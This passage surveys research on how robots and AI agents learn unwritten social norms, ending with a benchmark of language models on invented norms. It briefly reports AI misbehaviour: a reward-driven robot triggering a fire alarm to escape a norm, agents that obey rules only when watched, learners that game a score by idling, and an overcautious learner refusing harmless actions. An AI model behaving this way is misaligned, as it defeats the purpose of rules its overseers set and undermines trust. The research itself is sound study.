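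Some teachers can avoid part of the problem by describing what matters instead of naming an action. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions, which tell an agent what to do, with descriptions, which tell it what is valuable. In the paper's model, instructions work better when the agent has little autonomy, and descriptions when it has to act independently. "Put that mug back" is enough for a robot under supervision, but "people here are attached to their own mugs" will help it more when it tidies the kitchen alone. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) presents a system that learns from ordinary sentences and distinguishes what is normal from what is normative, so that it does not mistake a remark about what people usually do for a duty.

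### Asking a human partner

A robot can ask about norms instead of waiting, perhaps for a long time, for someone to state them. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, had Pepper, a humanoid robot, do this. They drove it through two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens at Penn State University. In each room, Pepper filmed for 20 seconds while turning its head, then named the type of room or said that the type was new to it. The experimenter typed in the correct name. Pepper then asked up to three randomly chosen yes/no questions about whether it was allowed to talk loudly, talk quietly, be quiet, listen, watch or walk there.

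Pepper recognised four of the five new types of room as new and named four of the five rooms whose type it had seen before. Learning a place took about a minute, and the questions took another ten seconds. Ten rooms are too few for a reliable estimate of accuracy, but the experiment showed that a physical robot can learn places and their norms together, one short visit at a time.

Pepper learned something about 24 of the 30 possible combinations of six actions and five types of room. In six cases it asked the same question in both rooms of a type, and each time the experimenter's second answer contradicted the first. For example, the experimenter said that talking quietly was not permissible in one library but was in the other. The experimenter based the answers on earlier surveys, so the contradictions may reflect disagreement among the people surveyed, or "library" may be too broad a context.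 Pepper could not ask why the answers differed, so it had no way to find out which explanation was right.

Ayub and Wagner's robot also became certain too quickly. It stores each norm with an uncertainty interval from Dempster–Shafer theory, and a single "no" sets the interval to [0, 0], which leaves no room for doubt. In the library, the later "yes" widened the interval to [0, 0.5], but if the robot had stopped after one visit, it would have treated one person's opinion as fact.

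Among other norms, Pepper learned not to "watch" (capture images with its camera) in a bathroom, but it had already filmed both bathrooms in order to recognise them. Asking about a norm doesn't help if the robot breaks it before it can ask, so some rules have to be in place before the robot arrives. The experiment covered only learning, and Ayub and Wagner left it to later work to make Pepper act on the answers.

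### Correction as reward

Praise and scolding give a learner less information than a stated rule, but the learner can use them without understanding language. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (its way of choosing an action in each situation) to collect more reward. If the reward depends only on the task, the agent will break any norm that slows it down. For example, an agent rewarded only for getting batteries out of a shop has no reason to pay for them.

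Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, solve this by calculating the reward from norms that the designers write down. They describe an "institution", in this case a store, in terms of roles (a buyer), actions (getting goods, paying) and objects (goods, a place to pay). Its norms are that the buyer must get the right goods, pay at the right place and get the goods before paying. The designers then connect these terms to a particular setting, so that "buyer" refers to the simulated robot Robby and "goods" to a pack of batteries. While Robby acts, a program checks whether each norm is fulfilled, violated or still open. Robby receives a reward of 1 when it has fulfilled them all.

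With 13 kinds of goods on the shelves, Robby learned to shop properly in only one of ten training runs when its input covered every detail of its surroundings, or 162 numbers at each step. Tomic and colleagues then limited the input to details about the things that the norms mention. This reduced it to 39 numbers, and nearly all the runs succeeded. With the same trained policy, Robby also bought a drill when "goods" referred to a drill. The policy also worked in a factory yard, where a slower robot had to lift a box from a conveyor belt and drop it at a hatch. A robot that trained from scratch in the yard made no progress in four million steps.

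This transfer is useful, but it also indicates how little of the norm the policy contains. To make the factory task fit, Tomic and colleagues matched "pay" to leaving a box at the hatch. The policy contains only a pattern of going to one thing and then another. The ideas of buying and of anyone's right to payment exist only in the labels the designers chose.

Rewarding an agent separately for each norm can also teach it to break one norm and collect the rewards for the rest. When Tomic and colleagues added the requirement to leave through the door after paying, they avoided this by either stopping all further rewards after a violation or restarting the exercise. Restarting worked slightly better.

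Residents won't write down institutions, so a care robot would have to learn from what they say about its actions. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compares a teacher's instructions, which name the action the learner should have taken, with grades, which rate the action it took. The learner moves through a grid of 50 coloured cells and must reach a goal without entering cells of a prohibited colour. It keeps an estimate w of how much each of five colours is worth, and w determines π(a | s; w), the probability that it takes action a in situation s. After an instruction, it changes w to make the named action more probable. After a grade f, it changes w to reduce −f log π(a | s; w), which makes the graded action more probable if f is positive and less probable if f is negative.

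The teachers were programs. Some graded each move by comparing it with ideal behaviour, and their agents reached the goal and broke few norms, provided the agents gave enough weight to future rewards. Other teachers graded the agent's whole current policy by its long-term consequences, and their agents either reached the goal but broke many norms, or broke few norms but rarely reached the goal. When teachers combined instruction with grading, more instruction tended to reduce violations and more grading tended to increase success. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% grading was the best compromise, though the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

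People seem to mix teaching methods. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot proper behavior in a health-care setting, and 89.5% of them both instructed it and evaluated the actions it proposed. They switched between the two depending on the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) reports that a learner does better when teachers can comment on whole rooms instead of single steps. This makes teaching by reward more like stating a rule, since "stay out of the bedrooms" covers thousands of movements.

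Untrained people can also keep giving evaluative feedback outside a laboratory. In a thesis on teachable robots, Tarakli (2026) had primary school pupils teach robots this way, with several child-robot pairs working in a classroom at once. The children were more engaged than when they practised alone. However, they were teaching lesson material, where a robot's wrong answer harms no one.

### Why reward is not enough

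A robot that learned a care home's norms from feedback on its own actions would have to break many of them first. Malle and colleagues reject this kind of trial and error around people. A robot could practise in a virtual world, but somebody would have to build the home's norms into that world, which may be as much work as building them into the robot. People also give uneven feedback in ordinary life. They rarely praise someone for standing in line, so a robot that depends on approval will get little feedback on the prescriptions it already follows.

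Another difficulty is that a reward does not specify a rule. The learner in the coloured grid ends up with five numbers. A low value for red may mean that people forbid red cells, that crossing them takes longer or that one teacher dislikes the colour, and the agent cannot distinguish or explain these reasons. Robby's norms are in words only because the designers wrote them, and Robby could not explain why it pays. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from other people's behaviour, has the same problem unless the designer adds explicit norms.

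### Combining built-in and learned norms

These problems support the combination of built-in and learned norms that Malle and colleagues recommended in 2019. In their proposal, the robot learns through instruction, observation, approval and disapproval, and by asking for advice. Built-in norms are best for preventing mistakes that nobody should suffer even once, such as filming in a bathroom. The robot will have many people around it to teach it the rest. Some will teach badly or maliciously, as happens with children, but Malle and colleagues trust the community to make up for them.

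Malle and colleagues' 2020 plan includes a "norm-learning game" in which a program without a body receives a context, proposes a sequence of actions, and gets feedback from a person. The program can therefore learn from a mistake, such as proposing to enter a bedroom without knocking, without disturbing anyone. Once its collection of norms has improved, a simulated robot practises with people in virtual reality, and it moves to a physical body only if it proves reliable. But a person who approves a plan on a screen may overlook something that would bother them in the corridor, such as how close the robot comes to a wheelchair.

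Several newer systems use explicit norms to direct a learning agent. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, use expert demonstrations to work out which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain situations. The agent must then take the obligatory actions, which leaves it far fewer possibilities to explore. In Alcaraz's *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), artificial advisers, each representing a stakeholder such as the user or the manufacturer, argue about whether a norm applies in the present situation, and their verdict guides the learner. Because writing out every exception by hand would take too long, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons for and against applying a norm.

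When a norm has exceptions, a learner can obey it and still defeat its purpose by bringing about the circumstances in which it no longer applies. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. For example, if staff may enter without knocking when a fire alarm sounds, a robot rewarded for quick deliveries might learn to set off the alarm to save time. Adding explicit norms to a learner makes its conduct easier to inspect, but does not by itself make the learner pursue the norms' purposes.

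### Raising a robot

Some researchers would rather start with a learner that can come to care about right and wrong. Rini (2017), in *Raising good robots*, points out that people already teach morals to minds they did not design, through parenting, and asks whether this could work for robots. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose starting with a robot that has something like a physiology, with internal states that can go well or badly. Their robot would learn right and wrong by interacting and empathising with others, and more advanced abilities would build on this foundation. They contrast it with robots whose ethics consists of reasoning about principles.

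Raising a robot like a child is attractive because a child does not need a separate rule for every situation, and understands a correction partly through its effect on somebody else. But parenting relies on traits children already have, including an interest in other people's approval, and a designer would have to supply a substitute for these first. Parenting also takes years and involves many small offences, which people forgive more readily in a toddler than in a machine that can lift a resident. Malle and colleagues' hybrid uses the same continuous teaching but does not require the robot to go through a long childhood first.

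### What language models change

The work on Baxter and Pepper is out of date in some respects, because newer models can easily do some steps that were hard for the older systems. A current language model can break "Don't, that's Casey's!" into a claim, a prohibition and a reason without a fixed list of predicates. It can also suggest that Casey might not mind if the mug were going straight to the sink. Models that interpret images can recognise a kitchen without being specially taught to.

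But a model may understand an instruction and still not follow it, as Zhao and colleagues found when they stated the rules in *NormAct*. The robot must also remember a correction after the conversation ends, so that next week it still knows the mug is Casey's. It must apply the rule to her other things and stop applying it to the mug when she gives the mug away. Tan and colleagues built their graph of owners and explicit rules to keep this kind of record.

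A sensible design would have a language model translate what people say into such a record, and a separate program check each planned action against it. The robot could then quote the rule that stopped it, and staff could correct the rule. But the check would fail whenever the model did not recognise the mug in front of the robot as the one Casey had complained about.

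## Working out unwritten rules from behaviour and sanctions

Residents and staff will not teach a robot every rule of the home, partly because they have followed many for so long that they no longer think of them as rules. A newcomer has to work these out by watching. In 2019 Malle and colleagues sorted the evidence for a norm into four kinds: explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and other people's approval or disapproval. Each kind of evidence fails to reveal some norms.

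### What the evidence hides

Instructions are the most direct evidence of a community's norms, but people seldom give them. They tend to mention a rule when someone has broken it or is about to, so a newcomer who relies on what people say will hear mostly about the rules that people have trouble following.

Patterns of behaviour are easier to observe than sanctions. Someone new to a cafeteria can see within minutes whether diners clear their own dishes, and children infer norms from other people's behaviour from the age of two or three. But patterns mainly reveal prescriptions, because when people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see. A robot might spend a month in a common room without noticing that nobody sits in the armchair by the window, because there are many other things nobody does there, such as standing on the piano.

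Patterns of behaviour can also reflect what people want rather than a norm. In the earlier beach example, people queue for ice cream because of a norm, but eat it because they want to. Malle and colleagues suggest looking at how uniform the behaviour is, since people queue in much the same way but eat ice cream in many different ways. This is a useful hint, but it isn't conclusive, because people also walk upright in much the same way without a norm telling them to.

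An action's consequences help a robot tell whether people are following a norm or just doing what they want. Everybody at the stall would rather order immediately, so they probably have a reason for waiting, which suggests a norm. Holding a door open benefits somebody else, which also suggests a norm. If an act is rare and visibly hurts someone, as taking another person's ice cream does, it is probably prohibited. To use this evidence, a robot has to know what people wanted and what they gave up. Consequences are also little help with rules that require almost no sacrifice and benefit nobody in particular.

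Disapproval is the clearest sign of a prohibition. When someone scolds a queue-jumper, the culprit and bystanders learn that there is a rule, and the severity of the scolding indicates how strongly people demand compliance. But someone has to break the rule first, and Malle and colleagues point out that people express less disapproval in communities where most members comply, which are the communities where one would want to raise a robot. Approval doesn't make up for this lack of evidence, because people mostly praise conduct that goes beyond what a norm requires.

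### Why inferring goals is not enough

A standard way for machines to learn from observation is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour it sees. A common form assumes that a person in situation s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action. Under this assumption, people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes make mistakes. The learner tries different reward functions and keeps those that make the observed choices probable.

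Suppose the learner sees residents join the back of the line at the snack trolley. They may want a biscuit and be following a rule against pushing in, or they may enjoy standing behind one another. Both explanations fit what the learner sees, and rewards can represent either. Malle and colleagues object that, without additions, the method cannot distinguish actions that benefit the individual from actions that benefit the community. A robot that wrongly concluded that the residents enjoy queuing might try to help them by making the line longer.

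The method also has trouble with norms that apply only to some people. Malle and colleagues give the example of a classroom, where a learner that watched students and teachers together would conclude that the teacher was violating the norms. In a care home, the same learner might infer that nurses break a norm whenever they open the medicine cupboard, or that anyone may open it.

### Learning rules with Bayes' theorem

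Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, keep wants and norms apart from the start. Each of their simulated agents has its own reward R, which represents its desires, and assumes that everyone shares one set of norms. With a single possible rule, the agent acts to maximise

R′ = R − P × C × V,

where P is its current belief that the rule exists, C is how much it minds breaking it, and V is 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. With more rules, the costs add up. Because desires differ between agents and norms do not, the learner can treat something that agents with different interests all forgo as a sign of a norm.

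The learner begins with a list of candidate rules and a prior probability for each. After every observation, it raises the probability of the rules that made the observation more likely. Suppose a robot wonders whether there is a rule against entering one corner of the common room, and gives this a probability of 0.1. Twenty people then pass the corner and all keep out. The robot assumes that each would do so with a probability of 0.98 if there were a rule and 0.8 if there were none, since most people have no business there. Then

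P(rule | 20 keep out) = (0.1 × 0.98²⁰) / (0.1 × 0.98²⁰ + 0.9 × 0.8²⁰) ≈ 0.87.

One person keeping out would have raised the probability only to 0.12. The evidence comes from the repetition.

Now a visitor walks into the corner and a nurse calls her back. The entry alone lowers the robot's belief in the rule to about 0.39, because people enter with a probability of 0.02 if there is a rule and 0.2 if there isn't. The nurse's reaction then raises the belief to about 0.97, if the probability of a sanction is 0.5 with the rule and 0.01 without it. Had nobody reacted, the belief would have fallen to about 0.25, so a robot can also learn from the absence of a sanction.

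The result depends heavily on how many people would have kept out anyway. If the corner were so dull that 98% of people avoided it without any rule, the twenty passers-by would leave the belief at 0.1. This is the invisible prohibition that Malle and colleagues describe. Nearly all the evidence then comes from the sanction, and seeing one person enter and be rebuked raises the belief from 0.1 to 0.85. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. If the twenty came past in five groups and each group followed its leader, the robot would have only five independent observations, and its belief should be about 0.23.

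Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their Bayesian learner in a simulated world where agents eat apples, keep a river clean and have their own territories. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as the cleaner's duty to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. A fourth agent, given a list of 68 candidate rules, watched them and learned most of the five norms within 300 steps. Methods that adjust habits through reward, without representing any rules, have needed millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian learner, because it started with the list of candidates and a working model of how the others plan.

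The learner also accepted far too many rules. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. For example, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted, because it had never seen anyone move under those conditions. The cleaner never let the river get so dirty. The learner also judged each candidate rule separately, so behaviour that one rule already explained still counted as evidence for similar rules with slightly different thresholds. A care robot with this fault would offend few people, but it would refuse to do many harmless things.

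The learner missed a real norm for a different reason. One of the experienced agents, the farmer, was supposed to pay the cleaner in apples but had to chase the cleaner to do so. The learner often took missing payments to mean that no such duty existed, and its belief in the norm averaged only 0.4. People can generally tell when someone is trying and failing to do their duty, but this learner had no way to represent a failed attempt.

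In another experiment, experienced agents "died" and novices replaced them. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties tied to a role sometimes disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Apples are tempting, so every apple an agent passes up is evidence of the ban, and everyone obeys it. A cleaner's duty shows only in the conduct of the one or two agents who have the job. Malle and colleagues would expect prohibitions to be harder to observe than prescriptions, but a rule's visibility also depends on how much people want to break it and how many people it binds.

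These experiments involved no punishment. The agents complied because their designers made them averse to breaking norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that sanctions would give agents more evidence that a norm exists and another reason to comply with it.

### Where sanctions come from

The example of the corner relies on the assumption that a nurse would bother to call the visitor back. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, focus on why ordinary people punish and how they come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms focus on why people comply. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) set out the theory in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

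In this theory, a system of norms is an equilibrium, a stable pattern in which each person's behaviour makes sense given what others do. It depends on third-party punishment, which is punishment by people the offence did not harm. If people can predict which acts will be punished, even purely selfish people will avoid those acts, so a community that solves the problem of punishment needs no separate solution for compliance.

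It is still an open question why people take the trouble to punish. They may have a taste for it, or they may face punishment themselves if they let an offence pass. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that punishing signals continued support for the system, which would collapse without that support. To punish the same acts, people also need a shared way to tell which acts are punishable. Hadfield and Weingast call the source of this a classification institution. In small foraging bands, it may be no more than talk around the fire. Large societies have courts and legislatures, which can settle disputes and change the rules without causing the whole system to collapse. Classification and enforcement can be separate. In medieval Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules, and private individuals enforced them.

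A robot new to a community that accepts this theory will look for more than behaviour. If the residents' committee decides on Monday that the television goes off at nine, the robot can't learn of the change from past behaviour, so it should find out who decides such questions. It should also be careful about inferring a norm from a single angry reaction. A resident who snaps at the robot for humming may be enforcing a norm or may just dislike humming. A norm is more likely if uninvolved people side with her.

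Normative competence is the essay's term for the ability to detect, attribute and adjust to sanctions. A sanction can be easy to detect but difficult to attribute. Suppose the robot crosses in front of the television with a squeaking wheel and an uncovered tray, and somebody sighs. The sigh could be about the crossing, the wheel, the tray or the programme. To tell which, the robot would need to see further cases in which only one of these was present.

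Normative compliance is the disposition to stick to a community's rules as they change. It differs from competence because a robot could be excellent at predicting sanctions and use this skill to find out when it can safely break a rule. Another robot might be willing to comply but unable to recognise a sigh as disapproval. Competence by this definition already includes adjusting one's conduct, so the two can look the same until the robot is unobserved. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want machines to have a counterpart of what Adam Smith called the impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer whose judgement applies even when nobody is watching.

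They also want AI agents to take part in enforcement, for instance by refusing to deal with a firm that breaks the law. If machines that never punish replaced many of the people who do, everybody else would have less reason to comply. The argument is persuasive for software that chooses suppliers, but harder to accept for a care robot, because residents may not want a machine to tell them off for jumping the queue.

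### Rules without an obvious purpose

Norms are harder to infer because some of them serve no purpose, and a learner that discarded rules it could find no use for would miss these. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates the problem with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips they took 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun.

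A machine that used inverse reinforcement learning to learn arrow-making might keep only the steps that help an arrow fly, and so break the village's rules. One man in the village made longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mocked him, and their mockery is better evidence of a norm than anything about the arrows.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such norms "silly rules" and contrast them with important rules, which directly benefit someone else when people follow them. They stress that arbitrary norms can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. For the Awá, bright feathers belong to the world of spirits and ancestors. The question is why groups keep so many such rules when following and enforcing them takes effort.

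One proposal is that arbitrary norms show whether people still enforce the rules. In a simulation of this idea, groups of 100 agents met in pairs, with one agent as the potential victim of a rule violation and the other as a bystander. The potential victim gained one point when an important rule was enforced and lost one when it was violated. Arbitrary norms did not affect the victim's score. Agents could leave the group at any time, and staying was worthwhile only if more than half of the members were willing to punish violations. The agents estimated this share by counting.

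In one set of runs, 60% of members were punishers and the agents were confident of it, as if each had already seen 30 punishers and 20 others. Meeting one more person who didn't punish lowered an agent's estimate only from 0.60 to 0.59. Arbitrary norms were only a burden in these runs. In another set, a shock had reduced the agents' confidence. Their estimate was still 0.60, but it rested on the equivalent of two observations. One person who didn't punish now lowered it to 0.40, and many agents left a group that was worth staying in. Arbitrary norms helped here because they gave agents extra opportunities, with nothing at stake, to see who would punish. When nine out of ten interactions concerned arbitrary norms, about 75% of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer arbitrary norms either collapsed or lost most of their members.

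When the share of punishers really had dropped to 40%, the groups with many arbitrary norms collapsed sooner, which was the right outcome because members no longer benefited from belonging. All of these benefits appeared only when enforcement took very little effort. The simulation may therefore explain small rules about dress or greetings, but it fits the Awá less well, since they spend half a working day on their arrows.

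Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) found a different kind of benefit in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. They trained groups of reinforcement learners to collect berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, the poison reduced the value of all later berries to 1 point. The agents could also zap each other with a beam, which normally lost the shooter 20 points and the target 35. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared in a different colour to the others, and whoever zapped it gained a net 15 points. Other groups had this taboo and a second one, on a harmless berry.

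Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came too long after they ate it. With a taboo, they first became good at punishing and then learned to leave the berry alone. The groups with an additional, pointless taboo ate less poison than the groups with one taboo. They also kept punishing accurately once they had learned to, while some of the other groups went back to zapping innocent agents. Their total reward was higher only in the middle of training, because every justified punishment still took 20 points from the group. The later journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), attributes the benefit of the extra taboo to practice, since enforcing rules is a skill and an extra rule gives agents more chances to train it.

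However, the program marked the offenders and paid the punishers, so the agents never had to discover what the norms were. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents had to work out the norms themselves. Each agent could see every zap in the group and trained a classifier, a small network that predicted whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent received a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted disapproval and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it didn't.

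In one of their games, berries grew faster the more one colour dominated the field. Half of the agents preferred red and half green, but all did best if they agreed on one colour. Groups with the classifier agreed more often and earned more. They punished about as often as groups without it, so the gain must have come from whom they punished. Sometimes a group settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because the first random plantings and punishments happened to favour it. A newcomer who tried to infer this norm from the agents' preferences would have got it wrong.

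Vinitsky and colleagues also tested agents in a game about cleaning a polluted river. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they had witnessed themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents that could see every sanction. A care robot that spends its day on one floor will have the same handicap unless people tell it about sanctions elsewhere. The researchers normally stopped training the classifiers after a certain time. When they continued the training, the group's rewards rose and then fell again. They could not establish the cause, but one plausible explanation is that once nobody did the forbidden thing, the classifiers received no more examples of it and stopped recognising it as forbidden. A robot that stores its norms as explicit rules would be less likely to lose them this way.

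Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw practical lessons from the difference between important and arbitrary rules. Important rules should vary between places only for a reason, while arbitrary ones can vary without one. A robot that moves to another home can therefore expect the ban on hitting to hold there, but it should learn the rules of the snack queue from scratch. If it can't follow every rule, as in a fire, it should give up the arbitrary ones first.

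Arbitrary rules are hard to tell from useful ones. Köster and colleagues mention that some Latin American communities add a handful of ash to the pot when cooking maize. People there generally explain this as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, and a lack of niacin causes pellagra, which can be fatal. A robot that skipped the ash because it saw no use for it would slowly make people ill. A robot should therefore be slow to conclude that a rule is arbitrary, and if it can't follow every rule, it would do better to ask people which ones matter most.

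Researchers can avoid this difficulty by inventing the rules. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests language models on 48 made-up norms, so a model that follows one must have learned it from the community rather than from its training data.

### Sanctions as information

In the berry games, agents avoid forbidden acts because being zapped reduces their reward. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose an account of human norms that does not rely on rewards. On their theory, people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. A person in effect asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. They answer by drawing on specific memories and on what they have absorbed from their culture.

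A sanction is information from other people that makes an action less probable once it becomes part of the context. It need not harm the offender. Leibo and colleagues give the example of telling a friend that the prime minister's behaviour was inappropriate. The prime minister will never hear of it, but the friend learns something about how people in that role should behave. What counts as a sanction also depends on convention. People may object out loud in one home and go quiet in another, so a robot has to learn how a community shows disapproval before it can learn which actions the community disapproves of. The title of a recent experiment, *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, suggests that people learn how to show disapproval by watching others.

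This account suits newcomers because most of the sanctions they encounter are aimed at other people. The modeller also does not have to decide what numerical value to give a frown, a choice that can change a simulation's outcome. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives influence people and that reward-based theories can explain many of the same facts, but they prefer their own theory because it is simpler. A prediction that only one side gets right would be a stronger argument. The remark about the prime minister does not provide one, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner could also treat an overheard remark as evidence without receiving any reward or punishment.

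The theories differ more over motivation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents need a separate aversion to breaking norms. For Leibo and colleagues, learning that people like oneself don't do something already makes one less likely to do it, so knowing a norm and following it would be much less separate. Language models, which they use to represent the mind, do not quite behave this way. In *NormAct*, models that had been told the rule still failed to follow it in more than a third of trials.

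Leibo and colleagues' distinction between explicit and implicit norms may explain this. An explicit norm is one that a person can put into words and that works only when they bring it to mind. An implicit norm, such as how far apart to stand in conversation, has become part of the network through repetition and works without attention. When the two conflict, behaviour usually follows the implicit norm. Leibo and colleagues compare this with language models, in which changing the weights (the numbers learned in training) shapes behaviour more reliably than an instruction in the prompt. A robot that has just learned about the armchair by the window has heard one remark about it but has seen many examples of people sitting in empty chairs. Further training on the home's own norms might make the robot follow them more reliably, but it would then find it harder to say which rule it was following,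 and staff would find it harder to correct the robot.

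## Testing whether an artificial newcomer has learned a rule

Before a care home relies on a robot to know its rules, somebody has to check that the robot has learned them. Watching the robot behave well for a morning is weak evidence, because it may have known the rules from its training, had no reason to break them, or memorised what to do in that one room.

### What a fair test needs

A test of learning needs a rule that the model could not have learned in training. A language model has read about queues many times, so if it waits its turn in a simulated café, it may have learned nothing there. *NormAct*, which includes situations such as crosswalks and dirty dishes, tests whether models apply rules they already know. To test learning, researchers have to invent arbitrary norms, and even these may not be new to a model. For example, a rule that every reply must open with "Great question!"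 is arbitrary, but some chatbots do this unprompted.

It must be physically possible for the robot to break the rule during the test. If a locked door keeps the robot out of the staff room, the test can't show whether it has learned to stay out. The quickest way to do the job should also break the rule, and only finished jobs should count, since a robot could avoid breaking the rule by doing nothing.

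The tester should then put the robot in new situations, because a robot that has learned to walk around the rug at snack time may have learned only a route. The tester should change the starting positions, the people present and preferably the room, and should give no further feedback that would let the robot learn the rule during the test.

Finally, the test needs two other agents for comparison. One is given the rule, which helps to separate trouble learning it from trouble following it. The other ignores the rule, and if it passes, the test is too easy.

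### Fifty invented norms

Li and colleagues' test, NormGym, has all of these features. It takes place in two-dimensional grids laid out as ten public places, including a café, a bank and a library. Each grid has six to ten agents, including the newcomer, and an agent's shirt colour shows which of three social groups it belongs to. At each step, an agent moves one cell or waits. The newcomer has a two-part errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.

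Each community has one hidden norm, which comes from a list of 50 in four families:

| Family | Norms | What they regulate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where agents may go | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How and when an agent may move | Nobody may move on three turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The shape of the queue at the counter | The queue zigzags, starting to the right |
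| Allocation | 11 | Who may use shared places | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right door |

When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross that everybody can see appears beside it for one step. If the newcomer breaks the norm, it also loses 20 points, as much as it earns for the whole errand, so a violation is never worthwhile.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café, where at least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. After every step, the newcomer writes down its best guess at the norm. Li and colleagues then freeze the last guess and run six new episodes for each norm, three in the café and three in another place, for 300 in total. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes both parts of the errand without any violations.

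| Agent | Success in the café | Success in a new place | Share of errands done in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Route planner that ignores the norm | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, succeeded about twice as often when it was given the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. Li and colleagues did not run this comparison with Claude Opus 5, so the cause of its failures is less certain. Both models succeeded only slightly less often in a new place, which suggests that they had learned more than a set of routes through the café.

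The models had different strengths. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of the café episodes with queueing norms, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation norms, with 48.5% compared with 30.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro never succeeded with a procedure norm in either setting. These results don't establish that Claude Opus 5 is the better learner overall. The three café episodes for each norm use the same frozen guess, so they are closer to 50 independent trials than 150. With so few trials, a gap of 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

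Four small models with freely available weights succeeded in at most 3.3% of café episodes. Li and colleagues also trained reinforcement learners from scratch for a million steps per norm, and these succeeded in 8.0% or 12.7% of café episodes, depending on the type of network. When violations and collisions were not penalized, the reinforcement learners completed nearly every errand in the café. With penalties, they waited on more than half of their steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing but wait, which a score that counted only violations would have rewarded.

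People reached 88% in both settings, but Li and colleagues based this figure on the best performance for each norm, not the average. Fifty participants tried two norms each, from a selection of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. If each person had only a 41% chance of mastering a norm, at least one of the four would still master it 88% of the time. The result shows that people can solve the tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to know, but it doesn't show that the typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

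### What the models learned from

To track learning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade every guess from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the real norm. Thirty people checked a sample of these grades, agreeing with 70% and disagreeing with 14%. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties.

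The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and almost never after other agents' permitted moves. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody may move within six cells of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model dropped this guess only when it received a penalty for a move of its own. A care robot that learned this way would have to break nearly every rule, and offend someone, to learn it. Most of the human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes.

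The model may have learned more from its own violations partly because it had a better record of them. At each step, it receives a record of the last ten steps, which includes everybody's position and whether the model itself was penalised. A separate list keeps up to five of its older penalties. Another agent's penalty appears only as a cross in the current picture, and the model has no record of it later unless it mentioned the cross in its own notes. Memory limits explain less in the case of the 173 moves, which came at about three per step. The ten-step record would have covered around thirty of them, though the model would have had to work them out from lists of coordinates.

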